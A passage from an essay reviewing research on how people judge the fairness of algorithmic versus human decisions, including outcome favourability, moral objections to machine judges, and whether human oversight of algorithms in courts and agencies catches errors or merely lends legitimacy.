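Inconsistency had the largest effect, lowering fairness ratings by 1.38 points. Chugunova and Luhan counted a decision as consistent if it followed one of four principles: divide everything equally, or let people keep only their earnings from effort, their earnings from effort and talent, or everything. Dividing the earnings from effort but not those from talent, for example, follows none of these. The algorithm was inconsistent in 13% of its decisions, against 3% for the humans, because it dealt with each kind of token separately. Participants reacted about equally badly to inconsistency from either source, but they did not rate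 a consistent decision as less fair for following a principle that differed from their own.

### Winning, losing and calling the procedure fair

Outcome favourability is the tendency to rate a procedure as fairer when it produces the result one wants. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured this tendency in January and February 2019 among 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read that an algorithm would examine their record and decide whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid work. The result was actually random, so those who passed were no more deserving than those who failed.

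Before learning their result, the workers saw the algorithm's supposed error rates for different groups. Half saw nearly equal rates, and half saw large gaps, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. On a seven-point scale, failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points, while the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. A worker's own result therefore affected ratings more than twice as much as evidence of bias against whole groups. Workers who had expected to fail and did gave the lowest ratings.

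*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) found that a model's bias had no reliable effect on how fair people thought it was, even when the model was biased against their own group. This result comes from 328 people in one part of an experiment in which people could improve their qualifications.

These experiments had no human decider for comparison. *For Me or Against Me?* argues that people who receive a favourable decision see little reason to examine how it was made, and so find it fair whether it came from a human or an AI. If so, objections to algorithms should come mainly from people who receive unfavourable decisions.

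The newest test, *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, March 2026), compared students' reactions to decisions attributed to an AI or to a lecturer in real university courses. Over four semesters beginning in summer 2023, 329 students in 39 courses at a German university listed the topics they wanted to work on. The same process allocated the topics in every course, but lecturers told students in some courses that an AI had made the allocation and in others that the lecturer had. The researchers found evidence against any effect of the supposed decider on perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. Telling students that the process was fair made no difference either. Their ratings were strongly associated with how much they liked the outcome.

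This association is weaker evidence of cause than the randomly assigned results in the Mechanical Turk experiment, because students rated the outcome themselves and someone who resented the process may have liked the topic less. The stakes were also low. Still, both studies suggest caution about surveys of claimants' satisfaction. An agency that approves more claims may receive better fairness ratings without improving its procedure, and so might one that replaces its staff with a more generous algorithm.

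### Identical predictions from a human and an algorithm

The human–AI fairness gap is the difference between how fair people rate a decision when a human makes it and when an algorithm makes the same one. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, measured it by keeping the predictions identical and changing only who had supposedly made them. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely they were to repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, others that a statistical model had. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

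Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each a prediction of default for an applicant who repaid. For some participants, the errors were about two men and two women. For others, all four were about women, so the predictions were wrong about every woman who repaid.

By the end, participants rated the model's predictions 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst's and were 0.53 standard deviations less willing to have their own bank use the model. There was no significant difference before the first error. The model's ratings fell further behind the analyst's when the errors affected only women, and participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model. In written comments, 11 people praised the analyst and two praised the model. Two people who had seen the analyst misjudge every woman who repaid still called the analyst fair.

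These results count against the idea that people judge only by performance, since the model and the analyst had the same record. They also fit Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human. But the experiment was small, especially within each type of error. By chance, 57% of those who saw the model were women, compared with 35% of those who saw the analyst. Mok and colleagues found no sign that men and women answered differently, though a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

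The German students did not care who had allocated their topics, perhaps because they saw no visible mistakes. An unwanted topic may be disappointing, but it is not clearly an error, whereas the loan participants learned each time that the prediction had been wrong. Visible mistakes do not explain everything, because Chugunova and Luhan's participants reacted to inconsistent decisions from humans and algorithms in much the same way.

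### Expecting less bias from a machine

Some people prefer an algorithm because they expect a human to be prejudiced. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants on average considered both hiring and bail decisions unfair. People who consider these decisions unfair have a reason to want them made differently, though not necessarily by an algorithm.

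How much people worry about discrimination by AI can depend on whether they have human bias in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first thought about possible discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about discrimination by AI. Thinking about AI also made people more critical of human recruiters. A survey that asks only about the risks of AI may therefore find more concern than one that also asks about human bias.

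Chugunova and Luhan tested whether fear of bias leads people to choose an algorithm over a human decider. All participants first picked a favourite from two paintings, a trivial preference that can still lead people to favour those who share it. In some sessions, they learned which painting their partner and the possible human decider preferred. They chose the algorithm 63.4% of the time when the human shared their taste but not their partner's, and 64.6% when the human shared only their partner's, a difference that was not significant. Revealing the preferences lowered their ratings of the decisions by about a third of a point, so they had noticed the risk of bias. But a taste in paintings is a poor substitute for race or sex, so the result is weak evidence about people who have experienced discrimination.

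There is little evidence on those people. Miller and Keiser (2021), cited by Esch and colleagues, found that people may see AI decisions as fairer when their own social group lacks representation among the human deciders. This suggests that an algorithm's appeal depends on which human it would replace. The Mechanical Turk experiment found no significant difference in perceived fairness by race or gender, but its participants judged only an algorithm. One participant, a woman over 54, expected to fail because she thought the system would put her at a double disadvantage.

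Groups that face discrimination may also fear that an algorithm will learn to discriminate against them. In 2020 Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after opponents spent about $10 million on a campaign that described the assessments as discriminatory. Dargnies and colleagues, cited by Chugunova and Luhan, found, however, that removing gender from a hiring algorithm's inputs made all participants more willing to choose it.

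### Why performance figures may not persuade people

The remaining preference for humans in Bansak and Paulson's experiment could come from doubts about the figures or from the kind of dislike that, in Antoniou's model, better evidence cannot reduce. The figures also left out due process, privacy and two things that people weigh against accuracy elsewhere: whether they can understand the system and, for job seekers, whether a human is involved.

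The survey gave respondents error rates as facts. A real court or bank has to measure them, and Bansak and Paulson warn that it is difficult to produce such evidence and make it credible. One reason is that a decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was wrong. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released commit a crime. Nobody can observe what the 300 people in jail would have done. The false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants who were jailed, could be anywhere from 0%, if all 300 would have committed crimes, to 32% (300 of 930), if none would have. A bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes, but only with assumptions that a sceptic can reject.

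For some decisions, no later event shows whether the algorithm was right. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but an agency can't learn from later events which level of home care a person should have received. It can count how often its algorithm agrees with professional assessors, but only people who trust the assessors will accept this as a measure of accuracy.

Even when outcomes are known, people can disagree about which error rate matters. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used to score defendants' risk of reoffending wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The report started a long argument over how to define fairness, and researchers have since shown that an algorithm often cannot maximise both fairness and accuracy. Critics can therefore challenge an institution that publishes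 a correct figure by citing a different one.

An agency that knows its system makes more mistakes about some groups than others may also have a reason to publish nothing, because openness could lose it support. In the experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu, some workers read that the organisation published details of its algorithm, including accuracy benchmarks, and others read that it published nothing. Unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by about half a point more in the first group. The researchers suggest that openness may have raised expectations of fairness.

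## Moral objections to being judged by a machine

Better evidence of accuracy can answer the objection that a machine will get a case wrong, but not the objection that a machine should not judge people even if it is always right. Many people seem to hold the second objection. In a 2026 global survey, most respondents rejected sentencing by AI even if it were more accurate.

An objection that sounds moral can be a concern about mistakes. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) describes a proposal by Google's People Analytics department to use algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. Management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected them, and the department's head concluded that the company "should let people make people decisions". The engineers may have thought that software should not judge their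 colleagues. They may also have doubted the figures, or feared that the software would overlook something in their own work.

### Reduction to a number

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a small British city about decisions that a computer system had made against someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. One participant complained that a statistical explanation was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the person's ability. Another objected to comparing an applicant with past cases because "he isn't the same person".

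Other participants accepted the statistics or wanted better ones. One asked how many past customers the system had drawn on, and another suggested asking applicants more questions or making the algorithm more complicated. People who want a better-informed algorithm object to its errors rather than to a machine making the decision. The interviews did not compare the algorithm with a human decider, so they cannot show whether participants would have made the same complaints about a loan officer who relied on the same statistics.

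In Newman and colleagues' first experiment, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either managers or an algorithm chose whom. They rated the algorithm's decisions less fair than the managers' (4.21 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). They thought the algorithm considered more factors but paid less attention to qualities such as leadership, attitude and potential, and that belief accounted for part of the difference in fairness ratings.

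On this account, people object because they assume that software turns a person's qualities into numbers and loses the context, so an accurate algorithm would resolve the complaint. But telling people that the algorithm has the information does not remove the complaint. In another of the experiments, 197 students read about a performance review that included a video in which employees explained their achievements and difficulties. The manager and the algorithm both assessed the video, yet students rated the algorithm's review less fair (3.87 against 4.35) and were more inclined to say that it would reduce them to a number. In 2020 or earlier, they had some reason to doubt that software could understand such a video, more than students have today.

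### Neglect of what is unique about a person

A patient may accept that an algorithm is right about most people and still think she is an exception. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called this uniqueness neglect, the concern that an AI is less able than a human to account for someone's particular characteristics and circumstances.

Longoni and colleagues found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI and would pay less for it. They attribute this to a worry that an AI would overlook what is unique about a patient, and participants who saw themselves as more unique resisted more strongly. The worry had no effect when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone other than the participant, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. Personalised care would not satisfy someone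 who thought it wrong for a machine to treat patients at all, so the worry seems to be mostly about errors. Surveys that ask about other people's cases may miss it, because it disappears when the patient is somebody else.

Pezzo and Beckstead's *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) re-examined three of these experiments, which concerned skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When the AI and the human performed equally well, participants leaned towards the human or were indifferent. When the AI had the better record, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, in favour of the AI. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues described resistance as one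 consideration that people weigh against others.

Patients will therefore accept a machine in place of a human provider if it is accurate enough. Medicine is a favourable case, though, because patient and provider want the same result. Defendants cannot assume that a court wants the same result as they do, and benefits claimants cannot assume it of the agency.

### Respect

A correct decision can still feel insulting. One person interviewed by Binns and colleagues reacted to an automatic refusal of promotion with sarcasm: "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that people suspect algorithmic evaluations of bias and, crucially, may also see them as lacking respect and dignity. CUHK Business School, in Hong Kong, describes three online experiments on AI in personnel management, with nearly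 700 participants. Choi Sungwoo, one of the researchers, says that employees who see AI turn their characteristics into numbers feel that nobody is treating them as human. Similarly, *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* found that algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through this feeling, not through workload. That study measured only associations, so unhappy employees may have judged the system more harshly.

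The demand for respect would in principle remain even if algorithms were perfectly accurate, but part of it depends on accuracy. Newman and colleagues point out that refusing someone a promotion without weighing all the relevant facts will probably feel disrespectful. Another part may depend on custom. Where most employers have managers assess staff, an employer that leaves the task to software shows that it is willing to spend little time on them. The insult then comes from the employer's choice, and could fade if software became the usual method. In the experiment on promotions and layoffs, participants rated the algorithm as much less typical than managers (38 against 67 out of 100), and people who found a process typical tended to find it fairer. The belief that algorithms neglect personal qualities still mattered after the researchers adjusted for typicality.

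Whether a machine's judgment seems disrespectful also depends on which human would otherwise decide. *Socially excluded employees prefer algorithmic evaluation to human assessment* (Sugitani, Togawa and Motoki, 2025) identifies one group that is less opposed, perhaps because people whose colleagues ignore them may expect little consideration from a human evaluator. Similarly, *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* found that college students thought AI graders were fairer than teachers because they considered algorithms more transparent.

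### A mind fit for moral decisions

Some people think a moral decision requires a decider who can think and feel. Bigman and Gray tested this idea in a series of experiments in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), mostly by asking people whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make a decision and whether the law or anyone else should forbid it. They averaged the answers into a five-point permissibility score.

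In the parole experiment, 240 people gave decisions by a computer an average permissibility rating of 1.80 and decisions by a committee 3.42. They also rated the computer as less able to think and plan than the committee (2.73 against 3.88) and almost unable to feel (1.20 against 3.70). These ratings of its mind accounted for about 60% of the difference in permissibility. But participants had read that parole depends partly on the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony. They may have expected a machine to handle these badly, in which case their objection would again be to errors.

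Other experiments therefore specified the outcome. An officer or a computer ordered a missile strike, which either killed a terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders, or missed him and killed four children. Success raised the ratings of both deciders but did not significantly narrow the gap between them. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, so a further experiment gave success rates. Participants read about a risky operation on an injured child and a doctor or computer with a 75% or 95% success rate in deciding such cases. The higher rate did not raise permissibility ratings for either, and the computer's ratings were lower overall (2.49 against 2.94).

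Participants gave a doctor who was right 95% of the time no greater claim to decide than one who was right 75% of the time, so they apparently treated who may decide as a different question from who decides well. Accuracy counted for much more in a separate group of 201 people, who had to choose between a doctor and a computer. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

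The evidence that a lack of mind causes the objection is weaker than the evidence that the objection exists. It consists mostly of associations between two sets of ratings by the same people, and the mental ability that mattered more differed between cases. It was thinking for parole and feeling for a failed missile strike. When Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, people rated it slightly more able to feel (1.95 against 1.14 out of 5) but did not rate its making the decision as significantly more permissible. Bigman and Gray suggest that people may find an emotional machine unnerving. The increase was also small, and 1.95 is still a low rating.

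*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people see a human judge as fairer than an AI judge, but that in some circumstances they see the AI judge as no less fair. The gap in perceived fairness had more to do with the outcome and how thoroughly the judge considered the case than with whether the judge understood the litigant, so the objection is partly to errors. Fairness ratings cannot settle the separate philosophical question of whether something that is not a person can hold authority at all.

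### Predicting which uses people will accept

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked whether a few moral qualities could predict how acceptable people find very different uses of AI. They described 100 uses, half personal and half organisational, and surveyed 589 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 uses, so about 70 people judged each one. Participants first ticked any of five qualities that applied to a use: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

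The table shows the average rating for six public or workplace decisions and the share of people who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Judge in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
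| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 27% | 25% | 52% |

The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses, with each use predicted by a calculation based on the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. This result may be partly circular, because someone who dislikes a use may rate it badly on every quality. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with measures that gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the qualities still predicted 46.6%. The two groups mostly agreed about which uses were risky but hardly at all about which were beneficial.

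Their equation for organisational uses allows a rough estimate of how much of the objection to AI sentencing would survive perfect performance. It starts at 5.92 and changes with the share of people who tick each quality:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

For AI sentencing, the equation predicts a rating of 1.83, very close to the actual one. If nobody thought the practice risky and everybody saw a benefit, the predicted rating would be 4.16, just above the neutral point between rejecting and accepting it. If the other three concerns disappeared as well, it would be 6.97. Perfect performance would therefore produce a little under half of the increase from 1.83 to 6.97. This is only an estimate, because the equation compares different uses at one moment and does not follow a single use as it improves,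 and because a system with an excellent record might also come to seem less unnatural.

### A camera, a lottery and a sentencing table

A speeding camera has no mind, shows no respect and ignores what is unique about the driver. If any of these failings ruled out a decision-maker, it would rule out the camera. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, the closest item, automatic traffic tickets, was rated slightly below neutral but highest of the six decisions in the table. This may be because the penalty is small or because the rule requires almost no judgement, and the survey does not show which. The camera is harder to defend when a driver was speeding to get someone to hospital, because she needs a person to recognise the exception, though not to measure her speed.

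A lottery for school places gives children even less individual consideration, since it ignores everything about them. One participant in the British interviews nevertheless suggested, while joking about a Batman villain, that the fair thing might be to decide "completely randomly". A lottery does not evaluate children, so it cannot misjudge them or rank one below another. The German students who did not care whether an AI or a lecturer had allocated their topics were not being assessed either. People may object less to a mindless process when it does not evaluate them.

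The objection to machines is hardest to defend when the alternative is a human judge who must read each sentence off a table of offences and previous convictions. She cannot use her own judgement in sentencing, and software with the same table would reach the same result. People who object to both are objecting to mechanical treatment, while those who object only to the software want a human in the role.

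The largest experiment by Newman and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an algorithm or a human team ran the process, which weighed either numbers, such as hours worked, or personal qualities, such as leadership. Judging by numbers lowered fairness ratings by 0.28 on a seven-point scale, while using an algorithm lowered them by 0.17. The two effects were additive, so employees rated judgement by numbers as less fair whether a human team or an algorithm ran the process.

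Both effects were small, and only about 16% of the staff the researchers contacted took part. The two versions also used different criteria, so some employees may have objected to the importance given to hours worked rather than to the use of numbers. Still, people seem to object to mechanical treatment at least as much as to being judged by a machine.

When a judge uses a sentencing table, someone can answer for the sentence. She can say publicly that the table is wrong or refuse to apply it, and the public can blame her if she does neither. That matters to people, since 62% of those who considered AI sentencing thought it reduced accountability. But a human who cannot change the result, like the Australian assessors who can only watch the algorithm set a funding level, offers a claimant little more than the software does.

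## Human oversight

When people object to being judged by a machine, governments and companies usually respond by keeping a person in the process. Human oversight means that a person supervises an algorithm, can override it, or formally makes the decision it prepares. The term covers both a judge who reads the whole file before looking at a risk score and a clerk who signs a stack of printouts without reading them.

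### Grades of involvement

Oversight comes in five grades, from most to least human involvement.

- **The human decides with advice.** She studies each case herself and treats the algorithm's output as one piece of information.
- **The human must approve.** The algorithm prepares a decision, which takes effect only when she signs it.
- **The human may override.** The algorithm's decision takes effect unless she steps in.
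- **The human audits afterwards.** She checks some decisions after they have taken effect, and can correct them or the system.
- **No human is involved.** The algorithm's decision takes effect and nobody can change it.

In a hybrid decision, an algorithm makes a recommendation and a human has the final say, whether the human uses the recommendation as advice or must approve it.

The formal grade of oversight may not reflect the human's actual role. Australia's assessment delegates appear to approve each home care classification, but if nobody can change the funding level, this is close to having no human involved. A judge who is free to ignore a risk score but always follows it is only approving it. Experiments therefore have to describe both what the human is allowed to do and how much work she does. The experiments below cover every grade except auditing afterwards.

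### How oversight affects acceptance

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. Participants rated the algorithm less fair than the human, but human review eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer did very little.

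The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) summarised an earlier version of the study, which had more than 4,800 observations. Each participant assessed one arrangement. In the hybrid court, the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly, which amounts to deciding with advice, or briefly, which is closer to approval. Even the brief review closed the whole gap.

Chen and colleagues found that human review closed the gap between robot and human courts among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. In the earlier version, the gap was also smaller among Black participants than among White ones. This may be because people who expect unfair treatment from human judges see less difference between a judge and a machine, and are less reassured by a judge who checks the machine.

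It is surprising that a brief review was enough, because *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by three of the same researchers, had linked the gap partly to how thoroughly the judge considered the case. The study's design may explain the difference. Participants who read about only one court had no other to compare it with, so they may have been satisfied that a judge looked at the recommendation, without considering how long she took.

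Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, found that people notice thoroughness. They recruited 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of four arrangements. Participants read how their arrangement would work in three settings: police choosing an area in which to search everyone for weapons, a school board admitting students, and an immigration officer placing refugees where they are likely to find work. They rated fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

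| Arrangement | Grade | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides without an algorithm | None (no algorithm) | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official always does her own analysis as well | Decides with advice | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official usually relies on the algorithm alone | Close to approval | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides and nobody can override it | No human | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Thorough review scored higher than every other arrangement, including the official working without an algorithm. When the official usually relied on the algorithm, the fairness rating did not differ significantly from that of a purely human decision. The differences were small, and even the algorithm acting alone scored above the scale's midpoint of 4, so these participants did not strongly reject any of the arrangements.

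Perceived accuracy explains much of the preference for thorough review. After Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for it, the advantage of thorough review over a purely human decision shrank and was only marginally significant, but leaving humans out lowered ratings by almost as much as before. Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the official alone but still considered it less fair, so their objection, like the moral objections to machines, involved something other than expected mistakes.

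British respondents cared less about human involvement when they had to weigh it against other features. For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas or residents' parking permits. The systems differed in accuracy (80%, 90% or 99%), cost, openness, whether applicants could appeal, and other features. The algorithm's share of the decision ranged from 25% to 100%, with an administrator processing every application.

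Respondents were more likely to choose a visa system when humans made 75% of the decision than when they made none. The same was true of parking permits that depended mainly on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion. When permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion, respondents preferred to limit the human share to 25%. They may have feared favouritism, although the experiment did not test this. In all three tasks, human involvement mattered less to respondents than accuracy and cost.

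These percentages do not correspond to any grade of oversight, because a respondent could take "25% of the decision" to mean that a human handles one case in four or contributes a quarter of the judgement in every case. The result shows a mild preference for more human involvement, but not what people want the human to do.

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of systems with other flaws, such as low accuracy, but found little evidence of this. If respondents saw the administrator mainly as someone who catches the computer's mistakes, she should have mattered more when the computer made more of them. Respondents may have valued her for another reason, or may not have considered the features together while comparing tables.

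Human oversight does not always make algorithmic decisions seem as fair as purely human ones. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes research in which oversight narrowed the difference in perceived fairness but did not eliminate it. The algorithm's task may also matter. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, found that people saw algorithms as fairer when courts used them to gather information than when courts used them at later stages of the decision.

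### Control over one's own decision

People also become more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its output. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants had access to a statistical model and learned that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

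One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points if they chose the model, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A fourth group saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. Participants were much more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result.

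In another experiment, participants' willingness to use the model hardly depended on how much they could adjust its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control but not necessarily more of it. In a third experiment, people who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. Limiting the adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run than allowing unlimited ones, because people stayed closer to the model.

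This resembles the finding that a brief review satisfies people, but a different person has control. The forecaster could change a result that affected her own bonus. In a court or a benefits office, an official can change the result, but the defendant or claimant cannot. The experiment is therefore good evidence about why a caseworker might agree to use software, but weaker evidence about why a claimant might accept the resulting decision.

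### How oversight affects accuracy

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same forecasting task to measure both acceptance and accuracy. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, took part in September and October 2021. Before each block of five forecasts, participants chose recommendations from either the statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had selected the recommendations so that the model's and the person's never differed by more than two points.

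For some participants, the recommendation became the final forecast without human review. The others saw it already filled in and could submit or change it. Participants who could not make changes chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Those who could make changes chose it 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their forecasts (48 versus 41 out of 100).

Forecasts were less accurate with human review. The average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 without review, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so the difference did not arise because they simply approved whatever they saw.

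Reviewers were also worse at correcting the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the quarter of recommendations that were furthest from the truth, which were off by at least 26 points. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller changes (9.6 points compared with 11.3). When they changed a recommendation, they also moved it less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from a person.

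This failure is easier to understand because the reviewers saw the same nine facts about each student as the model and were not told the true results along the way. A student who did much better than those facts suggested would look ordinary to both. A caseworker who can telephone a claimant has a better chance of noticing that the file is misleading. The experiment is a fair test of reviewers who check a file against a recommendation based on the same file, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who can investigate.

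Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people change a model's forecasts made the forecasts better, whereas Sele and Chugunova found that it made them worse. The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. In the earlier experiments, people who could not change the model's forecasts often relied on their own, which were worse. In the later one, the recommendation stood when people could not change it. Human review can therefore improve decisions if people would otherwise ignore the algorithm, and worsen them if the algorithm would otherwise decide alone. The second comparison is the relevant one for an agency that can require its staff to follow the algorithm.

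### Deference and harmful overrides

A reviewer can fail by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Psychologists use the term automation bias for excessive reliance on automated systems. It includes doing nothing because the system gave no warning, and following a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gathered evidence that people both defer to algorithms that are wrong and override them poorly. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. When judges in several American jurisdictions departed from algorithmic advice, they often did so to jail defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Judges also often treated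 Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A judge who jails someone against an algorithm's advice may have good reason, such as information that the risk score omits. Judges' different treatment of Black and white defendants with the same score is harder to defend.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge several defendants in simulated criminal cases with the support of a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected the participants' judgements. A human reviewer is therefore not always an independent check on an AI system, because the system's recommendation can influence the reviewer's opinion.

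The remedies policymakers usually suggest have a mixed record. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Asking reviewers to reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation is more promising. A more basic difficulty is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to recognise when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

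Some reviewers do catch errors. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores the risk to children in reports of neglect and abuse. Staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Researchers do not understand well why reviewers succeed in one office and fail in another. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) observe that regulators increasingly rely on human involvement despite a lack of evidence on the real-world conditions that affect it. Laboratory results therefore give an office reason to test its review before relying on it, but do not prove that the review will fail.

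### Whether acceptance shows that oversight works

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made without any human involvement, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defined the word precisely. He argues that such rules assume people can correct algorithms, and so encourage governments to use algorithms they would otherwise consider too flawed.

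Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court was concerned about errors, bias and due process, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, and if it does, the judge's discretion has not removed the court's concerns.

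Green's argument rested mainly on documents and on studies of reviewers, not on evidence about public opinion. The experiments by Chen and colleagues add that evidence. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate. The problem can be set out in steps:

1. People consider a decision about as fair when a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation as when a human makes it alone, even if the review is brief.
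2. A brief review often fails to catch the algorithm's mistakes.
3. People will therefore accept the system to much the same extent whether or not the review works.
4. An observation is good evidence for a claim only if it would be much less likely were the claim false.
5. Public acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a benefits office's review works. If the public would accept 80% of offices where review works and 76% of offices where it does not, learning that the public accepts this office should raise her estimate only to about 51%.

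The first premise is well supported for court decisions, though less so for Black liberals. Acceptance can also reflect the quality of review when people know how it works. In the survey by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, respondents rated thorough review 0.36 points higher for fairness than brief review. Outside an experiment, people often learn only that an official made the final decision. If an agency published how long its reviewers spend on a case and how often they change the result, public opinion would be somewhat more informative.

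The second premise is less certain, because the experiments with court decisions described a brief review without measuring how many mistakes it caught. The Zurich experiment did measure accuracy, but its reviewers were amateurs with no extra information. They made many changes and still made the forecasts worse, which suggests that the problem extends beyond brief reviews. Regulators in Europe and Britain have warned that when humans agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as fully automated. That rule would apply to officials who approve everything but not to those who make frequent, harmful changes. A better test is to compare the accuracy of the final decisions with that of the algorithm's own in cases where the right answer is known.

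If the algorithm is accurate, people may be right to accept its decisions even though the review adds nothing. But they have no reason to think that the reviewer will protect them if the algorithm is wrong.

### Responsibility as a reason for oversight

A defender of token review can reply that its purpose is not only to catch mistakes but also to give the public an official to hold responsible for the decision, like the judge who applies a sentencing table. On this view, people who accept a briefly reviewed decision are not being fooled, because they wanted a person to be responsible for it and they have one.

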